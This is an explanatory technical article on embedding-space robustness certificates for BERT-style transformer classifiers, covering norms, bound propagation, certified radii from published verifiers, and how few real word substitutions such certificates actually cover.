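# What embedding-space robustness certificates for language transformers establish

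## How a text classifier turns words into vectors, and what a certificate is

A text classifier is a program that assigns a text one label from a fixed list, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, and an attacker can sometimes change their output with an edit that would not mislead a human reader, such as a synonym or a misspelling. A robustness certificate is a mathematical proof that, for one model and one input, no change in a specified set alters the label. Researchers have computed many certificates for transformers, the network design behind most current language models. A large share of these cover changes to the lists of numbers that represent words inside the network.

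### One review, from words to two scores

A classifier of the BERT type might be given the review "a great film with lossless audio". In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained a transformer on books and Wikipedia to fill in masked words, then adapted it to classification by adding a single output layer. Before the network runs, a tokeniser cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. BERT's tokeniser, WordPiece, keeps frequent words whole and splits rarer ones, often including misspelled words. *Pretraining without Wordpieces* (2022) gives the example of "lossless", which becomes "loss" and "less", with a mark on "less" to show that it continues a word. The review's six words therefore become seven tokens. The tokeniser also adds a special classification token at the front and a separator at the end, making nine in total.

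Each token has a number that identifies one row of a large matrix, the embedding table. That row is the token's embedding. In the common lower-case version of BERT, the table has 30,522 rows of 768 numbers each, according to *Multi-label natural language processing to identify diagnosis and procedure codes from MIMIC-III* (2020). That makes about 23 million numbers, roughly a fifth of the model's 110 million parameters. The lookup involves no calculation and does not depend on context, so "great" gets the same row in an enthusiastic review as in a sarcastic, negative one.

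The table has finitely many rows, but the space around them is continuous. At any one position, the lookup can return only 30,522 different vectors. With seven free positions, there are at most about 2.5 × 10³¹ token sequences, each an isolated point. The straight line between the rows for "great" and "good" contains infinitely many other vectors. Barring a coincidence, none of them is the embedding of any token, so no typed text can produce one. The network can still process them, because everything above the table is arithmetic on lists of 768 numbers. It computes two scores for the halfway vector just as it does for "great".

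The model next adds a position vector to each embedding. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) explain in *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer, that the design has no built-in notion of order, so the input has to include that information. BERT learns one position vector for each of 512 positions. It also adds a segment vector, which separates the two texts when the input is a pair and is the same for every token of a single review. Layer normalisation then rescales each sum, as *Extracting Sentence Embeddings from Pretrained Transformer Models* (2024) describes. The additions are harmless for a certificate, because adding a fixed vector moves the region around an embedding, such as the one for "great", without changing its size. Normalisation can stretch the region, so a radius measured after that step would mean something different.

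The attention layers then mix the nine vectors. Each layer multiplies every vector by learned matrices to compute a query, a key and a value. To update one position, it takes the dot product of that position's query with every key, divides by the square root of d_k, the number of entries in a key, and applies the softmax function, which turns the results into positive weights that add up to one. The output for that position is the sum of the values multiplied by these weights. Vaswani and colleagues write this operation as softmax(QKᵀ/√d_k)V. A small feed-forward network then processes each position separately. After one layer, the vector at "film" depends on "great" and every other token, so changing a single embedding affects all nine positions. The smaller of the two BERT models has twelve layers.

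To classify a text, Devlin and colleagues multiply the final vector at the classification token by a matrix with one row per label. With two labels, this gives two scores, and the higher score determines the label. Suppose the review gets 2.1 for "positive" and −0.4 for "negative". The margin is the difference, 2.5, and the label stays "positive" as long as the margin stays above zero.

### Distances and perturbation sets

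The verification literature uses three measures of distance to define which vectors are "nearby". Suppose an embedding had only two coordinates and a perturbation changed them by 3 and −4.

| Norm | Rule | Size of the change (3, −4) | Shape of the ball in two dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | add the absolute values | 7 | diamond |
| ℓ2 | square root of the sum of squares (ordinary distance) | 5 | circle |
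| ℓ∞ | largest absolute value | 4 | square |

The ball of radius ε around an embedding is the set of all vectors within distance ε of it. The three shapes in the last column come from *SoK*, a survey of certified robustness (Li, Xie and Li, 2020). For the same ε, the ℓ1 diamond fits inside the ℓ2 circle, which fits inside the ℓ∞ square, and the differences grow with the number of coordinates. Moving each of 768 coordinates by 0.01 is a change of 0.01 in ℓ∞, about 0.28 in ℓ2 and 7.68 in ℓ1, so a radius is close to meaningless without its norm.

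Every certificate applies to a perturbation set, the set of inputs over which the label is certified to be constant. For the review, the set might contain every input in which the vector for "great" lies in a ball of radius ε around its embedding and the other eight vectors are unchanged. The set could also be a list of fifty rewritten sentences, which would make the proof easy because one could run the model on each sentence and check the label. A ball contains infinitely many vectors, so they cannot be checked one at a time.

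Bound propagation gets around this by carrying limits through the network instead of individual vectors. In its simplest form, every quantity has a guaranteed lower and upper limit. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues used this form on image classifiers in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018). If one coordinate lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and another between 0.4 and 0.6, then twice the first minus the second must lie between 1.2 and 1.8 for every point in the region. A program called the verifier computes such limits for every number in a layer, feeds them into the next layer, and continues until it has limits on the class scores. The region is safe if the right class's lower limit exceeds the upper limit of every other class, a condition stated in *Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2021). For a positive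 review, if the "positive" score lies between 1.3 and 2.9 and the "negative" score between −1.1 and 0.6, no vector in the ball can change the review's classification.

### What success and failure of a verifier mean

A verifier is sound if it never certifies a perturbation set that contains a label change. Bound propagation is sound because its limits may be too wide but are never too narrow. Plain interval arithmetic produces limits that are too wide because it ignores how quantities depend on each other. For example, a coordinate between 0.9 and 1.1, minus itself, is always zero, but interval arithmetic puts the result between −0.2 and 0.2. These errors accumulate from layer to layer, so the limits on the two scores may overlap even when no vector in the ball changes the label. A verifier that can fail on a safe set in this way is incomplete. When it returns "not verified", either the model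 is fragile at that input or the limits were too loose, and Li and colleagues point out that the answer alone does not show which. Complete verifiers exist, but the problem they solve is NP-complete, so their worst-case running time is likely to grow exponentially with the size of the network, and they have not scaled to networks of ordinary size.

A certified radius is the largest ε at which the verifier still succeeds, so it is a lower bound on the true safe radius and depends on the verifier as well as the classifier. *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), the first work to verify transformers, shows how much loose limits can shrink it. For a three-layer classifier of Yelp reviews, with one word's vector moving in an ℓ2 ball, plain intervals gave an average radius of about 0.0000000007. The paper's own method, which expresses the limits as linear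 functions of the perturbed embedding and so keeps track of some of the links, gave 0.072 on the same model, about a hundred million times larger. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) tightened the limits on the products inside attention and got radii up to 3.6 times larger than the earlier method's on six-layer models.

This is also why the models in this literature are small. Shi and colleagues trained transformers of one to three layers from scratch and left out BERT itself because it was too hard to verify tightly with their methods. They also removed part of the layer normalisation, because this tightened the bounds and hardly reduced accuracy. Six years later Liu and colleagues worked with models of up to six layers and with TinyBERT, a compact four-layer relative of BERT. The accurate description of these models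 is "BERT-style". These papers also refer to one vector per word, whereas BERT itself uses two for a word like "lossless".

A failed attack is not a certificate, though people sometimes take it for one. An attack searches for a perturbation that changes the label, and the search can miss one that exists. Gowal and colleagues show a digit recogniser that looks robust on an image of an eight, because a strong attack with 200 steps and ten random restarts finds no perturbation of size 0.1 that changes the answer. Exhaustive search then finds a perturbation of that size that makes the network answer "two". A failed attack therefore doesn't prove that any radius is safe, though it may be decent evidence if the attack was strong. A successful attack does put an upper limit on the safe radius.

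Test-set accuracy is a different quantity, which measures how often the model classifies unperturbed texts correctly. Shi and colleagues' Yelp classifiers with one, two and three layers scored 91.5%, 91.5% and 91.6%, while the average certified ℓ2 radius fell from 0.483 to 0.149 to 0.072. Some of that fall, perhaps most of it, comes from limits that loosen as layers are added. The radii were averaged over ten correctly classified reviews, while the full test set has 38,000. A certificate for one review does not apply to any other, and high accuracy does not establish robustness for the reviews without certificates.

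### Why the method came from images

Researchers worked out most of this machinery on pictures, where a ball is natural to define because a picture is already a list of numbers, one brightness value per pixel and colour. Li and colleagues set up the general problem with inputs whose coordinates all lie between 0 and 1, which suits pixels. One of Gowal and colleagues' benchmarks uses small colour photographs and an ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255, so every value may move by at most 8 of the 255 steps of brightness that an ordinary image file can record. Any point in that ball whose values all stay between 0 and 1 is a picture, and rounding each value to the nearest step makes it one that a camera could have saved. It will also look almost exactly like the original to a person. So for small radii on images, we can assume with little further argument that the points in the ball are possible inputs and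 should get the same label as the centre.

The lookup produces only rows of the embedding table, and almost every point in an embedding ball lies outside that set. Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP*, observe that readers are more likely to notice an altered word or character than a slightly altered pixel, and that adversarial examples from computer vision do not carry over directly to text. The changes they list for text include inserting, deleting and swapping characters or words, substituting synonyms, and paraphrasing whole sentences. These edits do not necessarily produce small changes in the 768-dimensional embedding space.

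The mathematics still works for text, because bound propagation needs only a region of numbers to start from, whatever the numbers represent. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019) took the interval method from images to text by building the starting region from specific permitted substitutions. Other papers kept the ball as the starting region. *Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism Approximation for RNN Robustness Verification* (2025), for example, applies one verifier for recurrent networks (an older design that processes a sequence step by step) to images, speech and text. A ball suits speech as it does images, since a slightly disturbed sound signal is still a sound. For text, the paper briefly argues that ℓ∞ perturbations "still make sense" because its word vectors come from GloVe, a method that derives them from how often words occur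 together and places words of similar meaning close to one another. Even if GloVe does this reliably, it doesn't follow that vectors close to one another have similar meanings, which a certificate over a ball also needs. The ball also contains a great many points that have no meaning to compare.

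## What the certificate says, term by term

Most later certificates for transformers reuse the statement that Shi and colleagues set out to prove in 2020. They start from a text of n tokens that the model classifies correctly, written as a list of vectors X₀ = (x₀⁽¹⁾, …, x₀⁽ⁿ⁾). They then choose a set J of positions that may change, a norm p and a radius ε. The perturbation set is

S is the set of all lists (x⁽¹⁾, …, x⁽ⁿ⁾) with ‖x⁽ⁱ⁾ − x₀⁽ⁱ⁾‖_p ≤ ε for each i in J, and x⁽ⁱ⁾ = x₀⁽ⁱ⁾ for every other i.

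With two classes, the claim is that the correct class gets the higher score for every X in S. Let δ be the smallest margin in S. The verifier computes a lower bound δ_L on it, and a δ_L above zero proves the claim.

For the review "a great film with lossless audio", J might contain only the position of "great". The claim then covers every vector in the ball around that word's embedding.

Liu and colleagues define the property using the model's predicted label rather than the correct label. A model can therefore receive a certificate for a review it misclassifies, and the certificate then proves that the wrong prediction is stable. Shi and colleagues avoid this by testing only texts that the model classifies correctly.

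### What the proof holds fixed

The scores come from one set of weights. Retraining the classifier, fine-tuning it on new reviews or rounding its weights to save memory produces a different function, which needs its own proof. The proof also applies to only one text. In "a great waste of an evening", "great" has different words around it, and the perturbation has a different margin to overcome.

Every member of S has exactly n vectors, so a text with one more or one fewer token is outside the set at any ε, however similar it looks to the original. Even replacing one word can put a text outside S. For example, BERT's tokeniser splits "lossless" into two pieces, so replacing "great" with "lossless" adds a vector.

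The positions in J are fixed before the proof begins. Covering a change to any one word of a ten-word review therefore takes ten certificates, and even together they do not cover a change to two words at once. When J contains several positions, each can move by up to ε independently of the others. With two positions, each in its own ℓ2 ball of radius ε, the whole input can move by up to √2 times ε.

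### Which stage of the model the ball belongs to

The radius is a distance, and distances change from one stage of the network to the next. Shi and colleagues call the perturbed vector a word embedding and do not specify whether the model has already added the position vector to it. Adding it would not change the size of the region or the distance between two words at the same position, since both words would receive the same position vector.

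Layer normalisation, by contrast, can change the size of a perturbation. In its standard form, it subtracts the mean of the vector's coordinates from each coordinate, divides by their standard deviation σ, and then applies a learned gain and offset to each coordinate. If σ is 0.05 and the gain is 1, a step of 0.01 before normalisation becomes a step of roughly 0.2 after it. Two papers could therefore report the same ε for regions that differ twentyfold in width, because one measured ε before normalisation and the other after.

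Shi and colleagues' models leave out the division by σ, which weakens the effect but does not remove it. A gain of 2 still doubles any movement in its coordinate. Subtracting the mean also erases any movement that all coordinates share. In a vector of 256 coordinates, adding 0.01 to each is an ℓ2 move of 0.16, and the first normalisation removes it. A ball placed before that step therefore extends in a direction that cannot affect the label.

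Liu and colleagues formally define the perturbed matrix X as the direct input to the first attention layer. Read literally, this places the ball after any earlier normalisation, although they describe each row of X as a word. The placement affects how to check which words a ball contains. The distance between the rows for "great" and "good" in the embedding table is comparable with ε only if ε also refers to those rows. Otherwise, both words have to go through the steps that produce X before their distance is measured.

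### From a margin to a radius

For a margin that is linear in the perturbed vector, there is an exact formula for the safe radius. Let the margin be m(x) = w·x + k, where w is a list of weights and k a constant, and let the perturbation be d, with ‖d‖_p ≤ ε. Then

m(x₀ + d) = m(x₀) + w·d.

Only the last term can lower the margin. Hölder's inequality limits its size: |w·d| ≤ ‖w‖_q ‖d‖_p, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. Some perturbation of size ε always lowers the margin by the full ε‖w‖_q, so the smallest margin in the ball is exactly m(x₀) − ε‖w‖_q. It stays positive as long as ε is less than m(x₀)/‖w‖_q. The ℓq norm is called the dual of the ℓp norm. The ℓ2 norm is its own dual, and the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms are duals of each other.

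Suppose a toy classifier takes embeddings with two coordinates, a and b, and its margin in favour of "positive" is 2a + b − 1, so its weights are (2, 1). The word "good" has the embedding (1, 0.5), so its margin is 2 + 0.5 − 1 = 1.5.

| Ball | Most harmful move | Dual norm of (2, 1) | Safe radius | Point where the margin reaches zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | spend everything on the coordinate with the largest weight | 2 | 0.75 | (0.25, 0.5) |
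| ℓ2 | go straight against the weights | √5 ≈ 2.236 | 0.671 | (0.4, 0.2) |
| ℓ∞ | lower both coordinates by the full amount | 3 | 0.5 | (0.5, 0) |

Each radius is a strict upper limit on ε, because the margin is zero at the listed point. The radii differ by half even though the model and the word are the same, and the most permissive ball, ℓ∞, has the smallest radius.

The calculation uses only the weights and the embedding of "good". The result would be the same if the vocabulary contained no other word, or if "terrible" were embedded at (0.9, 0.5), where this classifier would label it positive.

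When several positions can move, their losses add up, because each can be moved in its own most harmful direction. Suppose the toy classifier reads two words and its margin is 2a₁ + b₁ + 2a₂ + b₂ − 1, with "good" first and "film" second at (0, 0). The margin is still 1.5. If only one word can move, the ℓ2 radius is 0.671 as before, whichever word it is. If both can move by up to ε, the largest loss is 2√5 ε and the radius halves to 0.335. Moving either word alone by 0.5 is therefore safe, but moving both by 0.5 can lower the margin by 2.236, to −0.736, and flip the label.

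### Why finding the radius takes a search

A transformer's margin is not linear in its input, so the dual-norm formula does not apply to it directly. Shi and colleagues' method finds a linear function that lies below the margin everywhere in S, then applies the formula to that function to get the lower bound δ_L. All the later bound-propagation papers discussed here use the same formula as their last step, but differ in how closely their linear functions approximate the network.

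The linear function depends on ε. For example, attention multiplies query entries by key entries, and the verifier has to bound each product xy when both x and y can vary. If each lies between −1 and 1, the plane −x − y − 1 never exceeds xy, so it is a valid lower bound. At x = y = 1, however, the product is 1 and the plane is −3, a gap of 4. If the ranges shrink to between −0.1 and 0.1, the matching plane is −0.1x − 0.1y − 0.01, and the gap at x = y = 0.1 is only 0.04. A larger ε widens the ranges, which makes the planes looser. The verifier therefore has to build new planes for every ε it tries and can't compute the radius with a single division.

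The papers find it by binary search instead. The version Liu and colleagues print starts at ε = 0.01 and doubles it until verification fails. If the verifier succeeds at 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04 but fails at 0.08, the search tries the midpoint, 0.06. If that succeeds, it tries 0.07, and if that also succeeds, 0.075. After a fixed number of halvings, the program returns the lower end of the remaining interval, a value the verifier has proved.

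If the verifier certifies a radius, all smaller radii are also safe, because their balls lie inside the certified one. The verifier can fail to certify a ball that is safe, so a certified radius of 0.072 does not imply that a radius of 0.073 is unsafe.

### The radii that Shi and colleagues obtained

Shi and colleagues trained their classifiers on two collections of short texts labelled positive or negative. The Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST) contains sentences from film reviews, and the Yelp dataset contains reviews of businesses. The models had four attention heads and vectors of 256 numbers, about a third as long as BERT's.

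The one-position experiments used ten test sentences of at most 32 tokens from each dataset, and the verifier searched for a radius at each position. The two-position experiments used sentences of at most 16 tokens, because a 16-token sentence already has 120 pairs of positions. The table gives the average ℓ2 radii.

| Data and layers | One position | Two positions, shorter sentences |
|---|---|---|
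| SST, one layer | 0.454 | 0.229 |
| SST, three layers | 0.173 | 0.083 |
| Yelp, one layer | 0.483 | 0.290 |
| Yelp, three layers | 0.072 | 0.035 |

The two-position radii are between 48% and 60% of the one-position radii. In the toy classifier, where both words had equal weights, the radius fell by exactly half. The comparison is imperfect, however, because the sentences in the second column are shorter, and the same change to one word may matter more in a short sentence than in a long one.

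An average over positions also hides the word with the smallest radius. When Shi and colleagues averaged only the smallest radius in each sentence, the three-layer Yelp figure fell from 0.072 to 0.042. The smaller figure is the relevant one if an attacker can choose which word to disturb. Shi and colleagues also propose using the radii to find the words that matter most to a sentiment classifier, since a small radius tends to mark a word on which the prediction depends.

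A statement of the result should also say that the certified networks omit the division by the standard deviation, σ, in layer normalisation. Bounding the normalised vector requires a lower bound on σ, which the verifier computes from the squares of the centred coordinates. When a coordinate may be positive or negative, the linear lower bound on its square is zero. With many such coordinates, the lower bound on σ gets close to zero, and dividing by it produces very wide ranges. Shi and colleagues found much smaller certified radii for models with the standard layer, at similar accuracy. Their main results are proofs about the modified networks and don't apply to a standard transformer, even one with the same accuracy.

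### Tighter verifiers since 2020

Later work has mostly kept the perturbation set and improved the linear functions. Shi and colleagues had split the softmax into an exponential, a sum and a reciprocal and bounded each separately, which loses the links between the inputs. *GaLileo* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) instead bounds the softmax as one function of all its inputs. Zhang and colleagues report radii up to 3.24 times larger than with Shi and colleagues' method, in similar running time. They also certify perturbations of three or more words, whereas earlier papers stopped at two.

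Two papers from 2026 improve the bound on products instead. The plane in the example above, −x − y − 1, touches xy along two edges of the square and is far off at the opposite corner. The plane x + y − 1 is also a valid lower limit, but it is far off at the corner where those two edges meet. Any weighted average of the two planes is valid as well, so the verifier can tune the weights for each text and radius. *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) and the paper on BuFFeT, a verifier by Liu and colleagues, both arrive at this family of planes, but neither compares its results with the other's.

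Huang and colleagues repeated the 2020 set-up with 20 sentences per dataset, taking 60 sentence-position pairs from Yelp and 50 from SST. Each pair needed about 15 queries to the verifier. The weighted planes raised the average ℓ2 radius from 0.1300 to 0.1415 on three-layer Yelp models and from 0.2706 to 0.2786 on three-layer SST models. Across all their models and norms, the increase in average radius ranged from 0.3% to 10%.

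Huang and colleagues also report a larger radius than the older method's in more than 85% of cases, counting even the slightest increases. On one-layer SST models with the ℓ1 norm, the older method still gave the largest radius for 22 of the 50 pairs. In theory, the weighted planes should never give a smaller radius, since the old plane is one of the options. But the search for good weights can get stuck, as they acknowledge.

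Liu and colleagues ran the larger experiment, with 1,400 tasks on ten models: eight transformers with one, two, three or six layers, trained on SST or Yelp, and two versions of TinyBERT. In every task one word moved within an ℓ1 ball. The new radius was barely larger than the older one for one-layer SST models. The gain grew with depth, and the new radius was at most 3.6 times the older one with six layers and about 2.7 times on TinyBERT. The new radius was smaller in only one task.

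The two papers' results differ less than they seem to. The 10% in Huang and colleagues is an average over pairs on models of up to three layers, while the 3.6 in Liu and colleagues is the best result on models twice as deep. In a small test at a fixed radius on a three-layer SST model, Liu and colleagues' method improved the lower bound on the margin by 0.46% on average. A published method for tightening the softmax improved it by 1.18%, and the two methods together improved it by 1.61%. I expect most users with shallow models to see similarly modest gains.

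The extra precision takes much longer to compute. BuFFeT's tuned version took about 16 minutes per task on the six-layer SST model, compared with 11 seconds for the 2020 method. At that rate, computing one-word certificates for every position in a 32-word review would take more than eight hours. On TinyBERT, a task took just under five minutes with SST and about three minutes with Yelp.

Radii from different papers are hard to compare even when the method and the model design are nominally the same. Huang and colleagues ran the 2020 verifier on their own three-layer Yelp model and got an average radius of 0.130, where Shi and colleagues had reported 0.072. With one layer, Huang and colleagues got the smaller average, 0.307 against 0.483. The models were trained separately and the sentences were different, so only comparisons within one paper's table show what a verifier adds.

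### What a tighter verifier changes

For a given text, a tighter verifier can prove a larger ε, and for a given ε it can certify more texts, but it doesn't change the classifier. In the toy case, no verifier can certify an ℓ2 radius above 0.671, because the margin reaches zero at (0.4, 0.2). A poor verifier might certify a radius of 0.2 and a better one 0.6. The model is equally robust in both cases, even though the certified radius triples.

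The larger gains on deeper models fit the suspicion that loose bounds account for much of the fall in the 2020 radii from one layer to three. No one yet knows how much of that fall would remain with tight bounds.

Tighter planes do not add positions to J either. Huang and colleagues' certificate covers a change to one input vector. They observe that in models with two or more attention layers, this change disturbs the vectors at all positions from the second layer on, and they take this as a demonstration that their method can handle cases where every position is perturbed. The method does bound movement at every position in the upper layers, but all of that movement comes from the one changed input. Huang and colleagues also note that the radius would shrink considerably if more than three positions moved independently.

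In *Are Transformers More Robust?*, Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2022) built an exact verifier, with no slack, for simplified transformers. They replaced the softmax with sparsemax, a similar but piecewise-linear function, and removed the division from layer normalisation. This let them write the whole network as constraints in an optimisation problem and search for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer. Given enough time, the solver finds the true safe radius. They applied the verifier to lane-departure warning, where the input is a record of recent driving, such as the car's speed and the estimated time to a collision. Their transformers tended to be less robust than simpler networks of similar size, though generally more accurate.

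An exact verifier of this kind would determine whether an embedding ball contains a vector that changes the label and, if so, return that vector. In Liao and colleagues' application, the vector is a list of slightly different driving measurements that a car might plausibly record. For a text classifier, it is a point such as (0.39, 0.2) in the toy example, just past the boundary, and someone still has to check whether any word in the vocabulary has that embedding.

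## Which real words lie inside the ball

Anyone with access to a model's embedding table can list the words inside a certified ball. Write E(w) for the row of the word w. Suppose a verifier has certified a ball of radius ε around E(w) at one position of a text, with every other position fixed. Replacing w with another single-token word v changes the vector at that position to E(v) and leaves the others as they were. The new input is in the perturbation set exactly when

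‖E(v) − E(w)‖_p ≤ ε.

If this coverage condition holds, the certificate proves that the replacement doesn't change the label. Otherwise, the new text lies outside the set and the certificate gives no information about its label. The distance and ε must use the same norm and refer to the same stage of the model.

When several positions can change, the condition applies to each replaced word separately. If the ball at position i contains kᵢ vocabulary words, counting the original, the certificate covers k₁ × k₂ × … − 1 altered texts. For example, two balls with three words each give eight altered texts. If each ball contains only its original word, the certificate covers no word substitutions, even though the perturbation set contains infinitely many lists of vectors.

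La Malfa and Kwiatkowska (2021) draw the same distinction in *The King is Naked* with two definitions. The Ball is the set of all vectors within ε of the text, and the D-Ball is the subset that the vocabulary can produce. Robustness over the Ball therefore implies robustness over the D-Ball, but the converse is generally false. They note that at ε = 0 each set contains only the original text. The D-Ball still contains only that text until ε reaches the distance to the nearest other word, so below that distance the implication is true but does not cover any edits.

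### Two more words for the toy classifier

The toy classifier's margin is 2a + b − 1, and its safe ℓ2 radius around "good" is 0.671. Suppose its vocabulary also contains "decent" and "bad".

| Word | Embedding | ℓ2 distance from "good" | Margin | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | (1, 0.5) | 0 | 1.5 | positive |
| bad | (0.4, 0.1) | 0.721 | −0.1 | negative |
| decent | (0.3, 0.8) | 0.762 | 0.4 | positive |

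The certified ball contains neither new word. The certificate is correct, and no verifier could prove a larger radius, but it covers no substitution for "good".

Running the model once shows that replacing "good" with "decent" is safe. But no ball around "good" can prove this, because any ball that reaches "decent" also contains "bad". The same problem occurs in the other two norms, since both words are exactly 1 away in ℓ1, and in ℓ∞ "bad" is 0.6 away and "decent" is 0.7 away.

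Deleting "bad" from the vocabulary would not make a ball of radius 0.762 certifiable either. The ball would still contain vectors just past (0.4, 0.2), where the margin turns negative. Even though these vectors are not word embeddings, a sound verifier cannot certify a ball that contains them.

A word can also lie outside the ball but close to a point inside it. The certificate covers the vector (0.5, 0.3), which is 0.539 from "good" and has a margin of 0.3. That vector is only 0.224 from "bad", which has a different label and is not covered. In general, a ball around one word includes points nearer to a second word once ε exceeds half the distance between them.

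*Learning to Perturb Word Embeddings for Out-of-distribution QA* (2021) reports on several training methods for question answering, one of which perturbs word vectors adversarially. To see how far the vectors had moved, the paper matched each one to the vocabulary word whose embedding had the largest dot product with it. About 20% no longer matched their original word. This figure measures drift and can't be used to estimate how many replacement words a ball contains, because a vector can match a new word whose own embedding is still well outside the ball. The dot product also favours words with long vectors, so the match need not be the nearest word.

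### A radius has no meaning without a word distance

Multiplying every entry in the toy embedding table by 10 and dividing the classifier's weights by 10 moves "good" to (10, 5) and changes the margin to 0.2a + 0.1b − 1, which is still 1.5 at "good". Every text gets the same scores as before, but the safe radius grows from 0.671 to 6.71.

The distances to "bad" and "decent" grow by the same factor, to 7.21 and 7.62. The radius is 93% of the distance to "bad" in both versions, so the larger radius is not a gain in robustness. A radius is informative about text only as a fraction of the distance to a word.

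The same change works in a transformer if the position and segment vectors are also multiplied by 10. In the modified networks that Shi and colleagues verified, dividing the gain of the first layer normalisation by 10 cancels the scaling. A standard layer normalisation needs no adjustment because it divides by the standard deviation, which cancels the factor of 10 except for the effect of a tiny constant that keeps the division stable. Two models with practically identical outputs could therefore have radii that differ tenfold when measured before that step.

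Trained embedding tables do differ this much in scale. *Assessing Robustness of Text Classification through Maximal Safe Radius Computation* (La Malfa, Wu and colleagues, 2020) lists the diameters of ten tables, where the diameter is the distance between the two words farthest apart. Before any rescaling, the ℓ2 diameters range from 0.612 to 21.15. One table, with 88,587 words and 50 coordinates per word, has a diameter of 0.664, so a ball of radius 0.7 around any of its words would contain the whole vocabulary. In the widest table, built from Twitter messages, the same radius is about 3% of the diameter.

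### The nearest word that changes the label

Shi and colleagues ran the classifier with every word in the vocabulary as a replacement at each position in their test sentences. They then recorded the distance from the original word to the closest replacement that changed the label. This distance is an upper limit on the safe radius. The table compares the average ℓ2 distances with the certified radii for the same models.

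| Data and layers | Certified radius | Distance to nearest label-changing word | Radius as a share of the distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST, one layer | 0.454 | 0.658 | 69% |
| SST, three layers | 0.173 | 0.590 | 29% |
| Yelp, one layer | 0.483 | 1.005 | 48% |
| Yelp, three layers | 0.072 | 1.090 | 7% |

For a position with the average values for three-layer SST, the verifier fails at any radius between 0.173 and 0.590, although no word inside the ball changes the label. Some of that gap comes from loose bounds, and the rest comes from vectors that change the label but aren't the embedding of any word, like those just past (0.4, 0.2) in the toy case. Enumeration can't show how much each contributes, because it tests only the embeddings of real words.

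The distances also fit the suspicion that loose bounds explain much of the fall in certified radius with depth. From one layer to three, the certified radius fell by 62% on SST and 85% on Yelp, while the distance to the nearest label-changing word fell by 10% on SST and rose by 8% on Yelp. However, vectors between the words that change the label may also have moved closer in the deeper models.

Shi and colleagues consider the gap reasonable because earlier work on feed-forward networks had upper limits roughly ten times the lower ones. I think this comparison slightly overstates how well balls suit text, because an upper limit that comes from words can stay far above the certified radius even with a perfect verifier. In the toy case, the exact radius is 0.671 and the nearest label-changing word is 0.721 away, a gap that better bounds cannot close.

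The scale problem also appears within this paper. Shi and colleagues repeated the enumeration for one-layer SST models with standard layer normalisation. The nearest label-changing word was 15.63 away on average, compared with 0.658 in the modified network. The two networks had nearly the same accuracy (83.0% and 83.2%), but they were trained separately, so the difference in distance is not purely one of scale. Still, a radius of 0.5 would cover about 76% of the average distance to the nearest label-changing word in the modified network and about 3% in the standard one. The certified radius with standard normalisation was 0.013, less than a thousandth of that network's average distance.

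These figures cannot show how many safe words a ball contains without the distance to the nearest word of any kind, which Shi and colleagues do not report.

### What an ℓ∞ ball requires of a replacement

For three-layer SST models, the average certified ℓ∞ radius was 0.014, and the embeddings had 256 coordinates. An ℓ∞ ball is a box with equal sides, which *NLP Verification* (2024) calls an ε-cube. A replacement word is inside it only if each of its 256 coordinates is within 0.014 of the original word's, so a difference of 0.015 in a single coordinate puts the word outside.

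No point in this box is more than 0.014 × √256, or 0.224, from the original word in ℓ2 distance, so any word farther away lies outside the box. A word at an ℓ2 distance of 0.590 has a root-mean-square difference of 0.037 per coordinate, more than two and a half times the 0.014 allowed. The nearest label-changing word in the ℓ∞ norm was 0.101 away on average, about seven times the certified radius.

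### Enumeration already answers the one-word question

For single-word substitution, the enumeration that Shi and colleagues used as a yardstick gives an exact answer. BERT's vocabulary has 30,522 tokens, so one position has 30,521 possible replacements, and running the classifier on all of them shows exactly which ones change the label. This requires no approximate bounds and tests only actual tokens, not the vectors between them. For a small classifier, it probably takes much less than the 16 minutes per position that Liu and colleagues' tuned verifier took on a six-layer SST model.

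The method also gives a more useful result. In the toy case, it classifies "decent" as safe and "bad" as unsafe, whereas the ball certificate covers neither word. Neither approach covers replacements that the tokeniser splits into several pieces.

The number of texts to enumerate rises steeply with the number of positions changed. Two positions allow about 932 million pairs of tokens, and a 16-token sentence has 120 pairs of positions, which makes around 110 billion texts. Shi and colleagues left enumeration out of their two-position experiments because of this growth. A ball certificate over two positions covers all the combinations inside the ball with one proof, so balls could be useful for substitutions here.

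The usefulness of a certificate depends on how many words its balls contain. Someone interested only in those words can run the model on every combination of them, without enumerating the whole vocabulary. If two balls contain ten words each, there are 100 texts to run. If twenty balls contain two words each, there are about a million, which is still feasible for a small model. If every ball contains only its original word, there are no substitutions to check.

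The proof therefore saves the most work when many balls each contain many words. That requires large radii at many positions, but in Shi and colleagues' experiments, perturbing two positions instead of one cut the average radius roughly in half.

### How far apart words are in trained tables

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *On the Sentence Embeddings from Pre-trained Language Models*, measured distances between BERT's word embeddings. They were investigating why averages of BERT's output vectors work poorly for comparing sentences, and they grouped words by how often they occur in Wikipedia. The last column of the table gives the mean distance divided by the mean embedding length, which removes the effect of scale.

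| Frequency rank | Mean ℓ2 length of the vector | Mean ℓ2 distance to the three nearest words | Distance divided by length |
|---|---|---|---|
| top 100 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| 100 to 500 | 1.04 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| 500 to 5,000 | 1.22 | 1.16 | 0.95 |
| beyond 5,000 | 1.45 | 1.30 | 0.90 |

A typical BERT word is almost as far from its nearest neighbours as from the all-zero vector. To reach neighbours at the average distance, a ball would need a radius of about 0.8 around the most common words and about 1.3 around the rarest group. Li and colleagues describe the space around rare words as having "holes" where meaning may be poorly defined. Because rare words are farther from their neighbours, a certificate with a fixed ε tends to cover fewer replacements for them than for common words.

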